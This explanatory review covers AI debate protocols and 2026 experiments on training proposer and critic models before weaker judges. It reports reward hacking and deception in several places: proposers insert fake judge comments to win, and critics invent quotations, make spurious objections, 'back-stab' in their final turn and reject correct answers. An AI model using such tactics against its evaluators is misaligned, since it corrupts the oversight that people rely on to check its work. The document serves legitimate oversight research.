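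The proposer gains if the critic's probabilities later shift in the predicted direction, or if the judge contradicts them at the end. Because the stakes rise each round, a critic that starts with false doubts and later drops them loses more than it gained.

Suppose an argument depends on nine subclaims, and one is false, but neither side knows which. The critic gives each an 11% chance of being false. The proposer will probably pick one that is true, but the critic will be off by only 11 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the critic will be off by about 1 point. The proposer earns almost nothing, so the hidden flaw no longer helps it.

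But a dishonest critic can state the same doubts about nine true subclaims. Together the doubts imply that the conclusion is certainly false, though each is only 11 points off. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments.

A sound argument can still win if it doesn't depend on every detail. Suppose that six of nine studies say a drug works and the majority decides. At least two of those six would have to be wrong to change the result. A critic who says the conclusion is certainly false must therefore assign an average doubt of 33% to the six studies, and the proposer can expose an error that large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $\rho$. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must satisfy

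$$\Pr(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The smaller $\rho$ is, the more stable the argument. The last column of the table shows $\rho^5$, which indicates how the work of checking grows when an argument has the same structure at each of five levels.

| What the conclusion needs | Doubt per supporting subclaim that can overturn it | $\rho$ | $\rho^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine subclaims are true | 11% | 9 | 59,049 |
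| A majority, and five of nine support it | 20% | 5 | 3,125 |
| A majority, and six of nine support it | 33% | 3 | 243 |

In the first row, the debate saves no work compared with checking all 59,049 statements at the bottom level. Mathematical proofs often have this form. Conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence are more like the third row.

The theorem guarantees a truthful proposer a minimum average reward if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly. A proposer that often lies will earn less against a suitable critic. An earlier version of the proof contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and this report gives the corrected definition.

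Much remains unproved about using the protocol in practice. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the outcome of any particular debate can still be wrong. The computation the critic needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. With nine subclaims, the formula includes a factor of $2^{27}$, or about 134 million. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but it constructs that critic using the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases debate is meant for. Training would have to find such a critic some other way, and only experiments can show whether it does.

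### Why fragile arguments stay expensive to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the first of these limitations with a simpler protocol. The critic can either object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. The objection resembles "not rigorous enough" but has an exact meaning. Both sides agree in advance on a limit for $\rho$ and on how the subclaims determine the conclusion, so anyone can calculate whether the argument exceeds the limit.

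If the final human judgement is correct, a truthful proposer with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, so false accusations never succeed. An honest critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the example with six supporting studies, at least two must be wrong if the conclusion is wrong, so a critic who picks one at random finds a false one at least a third of the time. Over five levels, the critic has at least a 1 in 243 chance of exposing a false conclusion in a single debate. With about 730 debates, the chance of exposing it rises to 95%.

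Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn people's judgements is to ask them. Suppose a conclusion depends on all nine of its subclaims, each of those depends on nine more, and so on for five levels, ending in 59,049 different statements. To be right 95% of the time, the critic and the judge must between them examine at least 53,000 of those statements. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks only one step but the critic has to search through the rest. An AI critic may be able to read 59,000 statements, but it couldn't search through a much longer argument.

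If an argument is stable enough, the judge may not need a critic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a judge questions a single model and checks a sample of the human judgements it relied on. If a result can be wrong only when at least 5% of those judgements are wrong, 59 random checks will find an error 95% of the time. The full protocols need further safeguards because the model might also lie about which questions the calculation required. Removing the critic prevents false accusations, but it also leaves nobody to direct the judge to a rare flaw.

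### Who has to prove what, and who speaks last

Doubly-efficient debate puts the burden of proof on the critic, so the proposer wins unless the critic names a step that fails. Prover-estimator debate puts it on the proposer, so the critic wins if neither side can locate an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the second rule as safer because it doesn't let hidden flaws through, although it rejects some sound arguments.

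Whether it is worth rejecting every long argument depends on how common flaws are and how much harm they do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 long arguments are flawed and nobody can locate the flaws. Rejecting all 1,000 stops 20 bad arguments and loses 980 good ones, which makes sense only if accepting a bad argument does at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may be true of a proof that a reactor is safe, but it is unlikely for a routine code review.

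The judge could also decline to rule. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan to let a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The judge then doesn't have to guess, and a critic that earns nothing from an undecided debate has less reason to raise vague objections. But somebody still has to decide whether to use the answer. If the default is not to use it, an accuser who wants to block it, such as a competitor, only has to keep the debate undecided.

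Speaking last can be a large advantage in an ordinary debate, because an accuser can raise a new objection in the final turn and get no reply. The advantage nearly disappears if the judge rules only on a step that both sides have identified. In the debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2026, switching who starts changes the number of bits the judge must read by at most one. A critic who points to a step in a fully written argument does speak last, but the argument already contains the proposer's answer.

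Another solution is to have both sides write at the same time. In the experiments described in Anthropic's update, each debater argued for its answer without seeing the other's text and tried to anticipate the objections. Nobody has the last word, but the respondent can't answer an accusation it failed to foresee, so a critic that invents an unusual flaw would face no reply.

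## Do AI critics trained to win learn to invent flaws?

The proofs about debate assume a judge that is always, or nearly always, right about the last small step. In practice the judge is usually a language model that makes mistakes, and training gives a critic many thousands of chances to discover which objections the judge accepts. Several teams published experiments on this in 2026. Where a critic learned to beat its judge, it learned to make false accusations as well as true ones. More surprisingly, the proposers trained against such critics still became more accurate.

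### How the training game rewards a false objection

A proposer answers a question, a critic objects, and a judge reads both and decides whether the answer is right. Training changes the proposer and the critic but not the judge, which is usually a weaker model, standing in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. Any reward the proposer loses goes to the critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an experiment by a team at Google DeepMind, the judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes favour the answer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A single model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, and it reasons privately before each message.

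During RL, the critic tries several objections to the same answer, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Suppose the answer is correct and the critic tries four objections. Three win no votes, and the fourth, which accuses the proposer of overlooking a special case, wins two of eight votes. The critic will then make more objections like the fourth, even though it was as false as the others. True objections have an advantage over false ones when the answer is wrong, because a judge who checks them finds the error. A correct answer has no error to find, so the critic can learn only which false objections the judge accepts.

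As the proposer improves, the critic spends more of its training attacking correct answers. Once 75% of answers are correct, three quarters of its attacks are on answers with nothing wrong.

### Spurious critiques and back-stabbing

The clearest case comes from a small experiment with publicly available models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and Qwen3-30B in others. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic objected, the proposer replied, and the critic responded. A shorter version ended after the first objection.

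With the Llama judge, the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one rewarded for matching the true answers. With the stronger judge, the critic made no clear difference, probably because that judge could recognise correct answers almost perfectly from the start.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts were correct much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The stronger judge's verdicts also became less accurate, but more slowly and by a smaller amount.

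The transcripts show that this change happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. The team called these critiques spurious. In the longer debates, the critic also learned a "back-stab" strategy. It said in its first message that the solution looked correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, then declared the solution wrong in its final message, which nobody could answer.

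Like the objection "not rigorous enough", a complaint that a solution is not a complete proof names no faulty step. It may be literally true. The model had at most 768 tokens (a few hundred words) per message, and a short solution can reach the right answer without proving every step. The complaint becomes a false accusation when the judge treats it as a reason to reject a correct answer. The team wasn't sure it had given the judge the right options, and thought changing them might reduce the problem.

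The team blames the game for rewarding the critic for every rejection but never for honesty, and for always letting it speak last. Having both sides write their final statements at the same time would stop the back-stab, but the critic could still be harsh in its first message. The team also suggests penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, but this leaves open who decides whether a critique is spurious.

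The gain in accuracy is weak evidence, because the published results come from one random seed and the team put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. The spurious critiques are stronger evidence, because they appeared with both judges and anyone can read them in the transcripts.

### DeepMind's experiment

The DeepMind team used more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debaters were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon exceeded it.

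Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack the judge. It added fake comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or by an opponent who had found no mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising.

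With a critic, the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. At its peak, the proposer got 74.7% of the test problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. The critic closed about 45% of that gap. The team considers the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

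The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. It comes from four runs with a critic and three without, and the team acknowledges that its statistics treat repeated attempts at one question as independent, which overstates confidence in the result. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of their training went to the proposer. A proposer that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover how to hack the judge. A critic-free run that trained the proposer equally slowly would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

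### Limiting critics to 150 words

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In the first trials, which had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer had to prepare for any attack.

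The team therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. With the 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The team thinks that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. Pointing out a sign error takes one sentence, but 150 words may not be enough to explain to a weaker judge why a plausible argument fails. The team hasn't found a way to allow longer explanations without letting the critic win by writing more.

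Even under the limits, the critic became less honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few.

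Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The team's default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. Another prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Both led to the same behaviour. This is to be expected from the rewards. If the judge is going to accept a correct answer, a critic earns nothing by confirming it but earns 0.125 by winning a single vote with a quibble.

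The judge did resist some bluffs. In one debate, the proposer had to find every $x$ for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and correctly answered $x = 64$ and $x = 1/4$. It had used an equation that needs special care when the first term is zero, and had checked that case separately. The critic called this a contradiction that invalidated the whole solution. The judge worked through the algebra, found the separate check sound and accepted the answer.

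### Invented quotations before a weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. The critic now mostly bluffed, regularly making up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. Both valid and false objections easily persuaded the judge.

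Letting the proposer reply made the judge better at recognising correct answers, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. In its replies, however, the proposer also began using capital letters and accusing the critic of misconduct. In early trials with the stronger judge, adding a reply brought no further benefit.

An invented quotation is easier to catch than most false accusations, because a program can search the original text for it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used verified quotations in an earlier experiment. Two debaters who had read a short story argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Attacking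 the opponent wasn't enough, because each debater also had to defend its own answer, whereas the critic in the 2026 games has nothing to defend.

### Critics that know the answer is right

In DeepMind's experiments with known answers, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so an inability to tell which answers are wrong probably isn't the main reason for false accusations.

The team doesn't know why the critic took so much longer to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or the judge may have been too resistant to changing its vote. Training critics with rewards for true verdicts therefore doesn't ensure that they will convince the judge. The critic's ability still matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that, without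 such training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Does the critic need to be trained?

RL is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested a cheaper substitute in 2026. For each question, the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model judged the results. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten solutions imitates training a proposer to win, and choosing the most damaging of ten critiques imitates training a critic. This "best-of-N" selection doesn't change the model, so the group could vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. The method still cost about $500 per question, and the main tests covered only 28 questions.

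Without a critic, selecting solutions by score made answers to programming problems worse even though the judge rated them higher. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead made almost no further difference. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

Even the ordinary critics had a false alarm rate of nearly 100% by design, because their instructions forbade them to concede that a solution was correct. The judge therefore learned nothing from the fact that a critic objected. The critiques were useful because some contained evidence the judge could weigh, such as a specific input on which a program would fail.

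That evidence was sometimes wrong too. One program computed how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a small network. A winning critique tested it on a network with a centre and two endpoints. The program gave six, and the critique put the correct answer at four. Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample. The program does fail there, but the correct answer is five, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and, on average, four more to reach the other. The judge correctly rejected the program after reading this mistaken calculation. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict rewards one like this as much as a correct one.

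Arcadia considers it an open question whether to train critics. Its samples were small, and the ordinary critic had an unusual advantage because the method averaged each solution's score over all 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted with the results attributes most of the benefit to this averaging, so a developer who can run only one or two critiques per answer may see less of it.

In DeepMind's early trials, by contrast, the proposer did no better with a critic that did not learn during training than with no critic at all, and sometimes did worse. The same was true when debates could end in a draw. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) also found that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones. In *RLAC*, however, the critic names one statement that is probably wrong and an external check determines whether it is, so the critic is not rewarded for persuasive language.

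The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn to write answers that a fixed critic attacks badly. Choosing among ten or twenty solutions gives much less opportunity for this. It also can't reveal tricks that the model almost never tries at first, whereas RL can make a rare trick common once it is rewarded. DeepMind found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did, probably because the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on many different problems.

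### A critic that learned almost nothing

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game, in which the critic gives a probability for each part of an argument instead of naming a flaw. The models debated questions about long texts, and larger models checked the final claims.

Neither side learned reliably. The critic's probabilities remained erratic, and in a sample debate they stayed close to 50% even though it had access to the original text. The proposer often broke its claim into parts that had little to do with the claim. Training hardly changed the proposer's behaviour, and its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero.

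The results mostly show a failure to learn anything, although the paper's summary says that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the critic. The paper lists the small models and short debates among its limitations. The critic was rewarded for accurate probabilities, with the larger models supplying the correct labels, so the experiment couldn't show whether a critic rewarded for winning would invent flaws. It does show that a theorem about the best possible players is little help if training can't produce such players.

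### Why proposers can improve while critics lie

A proposer doesn't need a fair judge in order to learn. It needs a judge who accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts a share $A_c$ of correct answers and $A_w$ of wrong ones, a proposer that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

$$R = A_w + p\,(A_c - A_w).$$

Suppose that before the critic learns to mislead, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The critic then becomes so persuasive that these figures fall to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, and the proposer's average reward drops sharply. But a correct answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. A proposer that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy raises its average reward from 0.22 to 0.26, so training still favours accuracy.

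The judge's verdicts, however, have become almost useless. If 70% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 81% to 48%, so accepting every answer would be more reliable than following its verdicts. Arcadia Alignment also notes that a proposer's accuracy can rise without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the reward carries some information on average.

Learning also slows down, because with a gap of 20 points instead of 50, it takes nearly six times as many single verdicts to show with the same confidence that correct answers do better.

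DeepMind tested an extreme case by telling the critic to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion. With the weakened judge, this critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

If the critic wins every debate, however, the judge accepts correct answers no more often than wrong ones. A judge who accepts 2% of each doesn't reward the proposer for being correct. This probably explains why accuracy collapsed when DeepMind's critic had no length limit.

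An answer may also escape criticism for reasons other than correctness. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of plainly written correct answers and 10% of plainly written wrong ones, but accepts 35% of wrong answers written in a confident, evasive style. The proposer then earns more reward for evasive wrong answers than for plain correct ones. It might do better still by writing correct answers in the same style, but on problems it can't solve, it will learn to be evasive. A proposer that admits a gap in its argument may be especially vulnerable, because the admission shows the critic where to attack.

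Invented flaws also matter if anyone uses the critiques. DeepMind plans to keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Its team compares the critic to a lawyer who argues for one side whatever the facts, and accepts that the critic may lie if this leads to better answers. That reasoning doesn't apply to a code review tool, because its users would have to read and check every invented flaw.

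Discarding the critic may be difficult because the same model plays both critic and proposer. In the blog post, the team warns that a model rewarded for cheating in one situation may become more willing to cheat in others, and presents debate as a way to prevent this. But a model that earns reward by inventing quotations as a critic is also being rewarded for deception, and the same model later answers users' questions as the proposer. The experiments measured whether its mathematical answers were correct but did not test whether it became less honest elsewhere. Training separate models for the two roles would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

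### Does debate reduce judge hacking?

| Experiment | Debaters and main judge | Effect on the proposer | What happened to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen experiment | Qwen3-30B; Llama 3.1 8B | More accurate than without a critic, in one run | Learned spurious critiques and back-stabbing |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Gemini 2.5 Flash; Flash Lite | Peak accuracy 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic | Found some real gaps, but also quibbled and bluffed |
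| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Qwen3.6-35B | Generally more accurate with a critic | Selecting the most damaging critiques added little |
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1B to 8B; larger models check final claims | Hardly changed | Gave unreliable probabilities |

DeepMind reports that debate reduces judge hacking, but in the Qwen experiment judge hacking increased during debate. The two results concern partly different behaviour. DeepMind's critic stopped the proposer from persuading the judge to accept wrong answers, while the critic in the Qwen experiment persuaded the judge to reject correct ones. Adding a critic can therefore reduce one kind of judge hacking and create another.

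This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's measure of the judge's performance counts both kinds of error, and it stayed stable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, so the other team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The Llama judge may also have been easier to pressure than Gemini Flash Lite.

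The length of the critiques is probably at least as important. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words, while DeepMind's critic lost reward for exceeding a limit of 150 words or less. DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge in the first trials, before the team limited length. The two experiments may therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Repeating the Qwen experiment with 100-word critiques would be a cheap way to check, since a single run of 100 training steps in that experiment cost about $250.

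## How often are AI critics wrong, and do judges check them?

Training can teach a critic to make false accusations, but ordinary critics make some too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) counted them in five pairs of existing models that received no extra training. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and then reviewed it in a separate role as critic. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. Three pairs worked on almost 1,000 programming-contest problems. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

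The critics had little reason to invent flaws. They were free to agree, and on the programming problems they were told they would lose if they disputed an answer that the judge accepted. They still objected to correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of their decisions on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on the programming problems. The false alarm rate, which counts only decisions about correct answers, is higher because many of the critics' decisions concerned wrong answers.

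| Critic | Task | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1.3% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 2.8% | 49% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4.4% | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 4.7% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.4% | 63% | 67% |

The study treats agreement with the proposer, rather than finding a flaw, as the positive result, so it calls a false accusation a "false negative" and a missed flaw a "false positive".

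All five critics missed flaws more often than they invented them. The puzzle rates are rough because they are based on one false objection by Gemini and two by Opus. The precision figures depend on the share of answers that were wrong, which ranged from 26% to 40%. If only 2% had been wrong, the larger Qwen critic's precision would have fallen from 85% to 24%, and the smaller one's from 67% to 7%.

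These figures count any objection to a wrong answer as a true accusation, even if the critic named the wrong flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on AI oversight shares this limitation, because it records whether judges reach the right verdict but rarely whether they find the real error.

### How an ordinary critic invents a flaw

On code, most of the false objections that the researchers reviewed came from simulating the program incorrectly. In one case, a Qwen critic had to track a counter that goes down at the end of each step. The critic did not lower it, concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and reported a bug. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty simulation.

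Opus made a simpler mistake on a puzzle. It worked out the correct grid, which matched the proposer's, but misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7 and called the 7 an illegal colour. When the proposer quoted the row again, Opus still insisted that the cell was a 7.

In both cases, giving the accused a chance to reply did not make the critic withdraw its objection. The researchers think false objections were rarer on puzzles because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up simulation can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run the program. That is plausible, but no model reviewed both kinds of task, so the difference could also come from the models.

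### Older critics caught more by inventing more

Early research on AI critics paid more attention to the flaws they found than to the ones they invented. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But the critic had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect. The same models could score whether an answer had any flaw and whether a critique was valid, so a developer could filter out some of the false critiques.

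Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and then to rate critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT. It found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

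CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one review, it correctly noticed that a program meant to open files only inside a certain folder would also open files in a folder with a similar name. It then objected that the program opened files only for reading, which was all the task seemed to need.

The team found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To manage this tradeoff, it generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose among them using a predicted quality score plus a bonus for each problem raised. Increasing the bonus made the critiques more thorough but also led to more invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

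Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their final critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. They were still less accurate than critiques written by people working alone, which suggests the contractors let some false claims through.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated flawless. A second person agreed that it had found a substantial problem in 24% of the cases where it objected. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic seems to have found many errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections did not reveal a substantial problem. Some of the 24% may have been false objections that the second reviewer believed.

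On difficult contest problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide and could not run either program. The critics usually failed to spot the bugs, so their critiques gave the contractors little useful information.

### False alarms in AI code review today

AI code reviewers can now open the rest of a project and run tests before they object. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models in November on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

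| Reviewer | Correct changes rejected (of 35), low / medium / high effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55), low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 37 / 26 / 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 36 / 33 / 27 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 / 7 / 4 | 43 / 35 / 28 |

More effort helped Opus catch 12 more wrong changes without more false alarms. This is a better tradeoff than CriticGPT's, probably because checking a suspicion more carefully can rule it out, unlike listing more suspicions. The other two models also caught more at high effort, but with one or two more false alarms.

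The false alarm rates ranged from 6% to 20%. By the authors' count, about one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, about 65% of Opus's rejections at medium effort would be justified, but only 27% of Haiku's. A team using Haiku at that setting would spend most of its checking time on correct changes.

Only one of these 27 false alarms named a defect that does not occur. Most of the others described something the change did, but the project's official fix did it too. As with the real bugs that people reported to curl as vulnerabilities, the reviewer saw something true but misjudged whether it mattered. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three models under test, classified the objections, and no person validated the results.

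The rates are uncertain. Two false alarms in 35 correct changes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked which changes were correct and altered 11 of the 90 labels. Under the original labels, Opus rejected between 10% and 17% of correct changes. For 32 of the wrong changes, the reported issue may not have required what the stricter test demanded, so some apparent misses may have been sound decisions. Two of the three authors work for a company whose software uses AI to review each change.

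Elaborate prompts don't necessarily reduce false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code failed to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make them more critical of it.

### When does a critic help the judge?

A false objection does less harm if the judge checks it. In the five pairs of models, the researchers compared judges that were given a critic's arguments with judges that were given only the proposer's defense of its own answer. They also had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by working through the code.

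| Judge | Task | Wrong verdicts without / with critic | Judge checked without / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19% / 8% | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 20% / 12% | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18% / 17% | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 24% / 22% | 67% / 53% |

The critic helped the first three judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. The changes for the last two judges were too small to distinguish from chance.

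*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* hypothesizes that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objection instead of repeating it. Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved, and neither held in the two that didn't. There were only five pairs, and the conditions always appeared together, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. Claude assessed whether the judges checked the objections, and nobody has compared its assessments with a person's.

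Two of the debates show what checking involves. In one, a program had to build a tree whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The judge first approved the program after trying the examples in the problem. The critic then argued that the program accepted totals too small for any tree, so the judge tried a tree with three nodes and confirmed the error. In the other, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

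A judge can also invent a flaw on its own. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code explicitly prevented. The judge had been instructed to construct its own counterexample, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged it to make one up. With simpler instructions, the judge performed better when there was no critic, and the critic's measured benefit fell by roughly half.

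Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and letting the two sides reply to each other added almost nothing. In the three pairs that improved, judges gave the same verdict with and without the replies on 94% to 99% of questions.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added competition mathematics and found gains in five of eight pairings. They also found signs that judges were "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the larger Qwen pair's judge scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so this gap exaggerates the critic's influence. But judges in the pairs that improved were also about as accurate overall as their critics. A judge may work through an objection and still usually agree with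 it.

If so, the judge gives little protection when the critic is wrong. This matters more when the critic benefits from misleading the judge than when it is cooperative and usually right. A commenter on the update objected that the set-up was not really adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a critic under pressure to win.

These tasks also had answers that a program could check. Judging is harder without such answers. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers' choice between two AI safety proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

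### Do models abandon correct answers when challenged?

Researchers have also tested more directly whether models resist false objections, by asking a question and then disputing the answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When the user instead made a false claim, models changed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments to wrong ones.

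Models are sometimes right to change an answer under pressure. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models changed their answers more often when the original was wrong, though they also abandoned some correct ones. Reasoning before replying protected the correct answers more. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of a challenge depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. With enough room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can lead the model to correct an error.

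The wording of a challenge strongly affects whether a model changes its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular test of this kind and found that naming a specific alternative answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt the user's claim. Good arguments for a wrong answer also mislead models. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong explanations taken from another model's real mistakes reduced performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of misleading suggestion. A critic that gives a precise but mistaken reason may therefore do more damage than one that is merely harsh.

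*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers about images and text. The models were about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation, and explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones. The explanations in this experiment defended wrong answers, but false objections to correct answers may work the same way.

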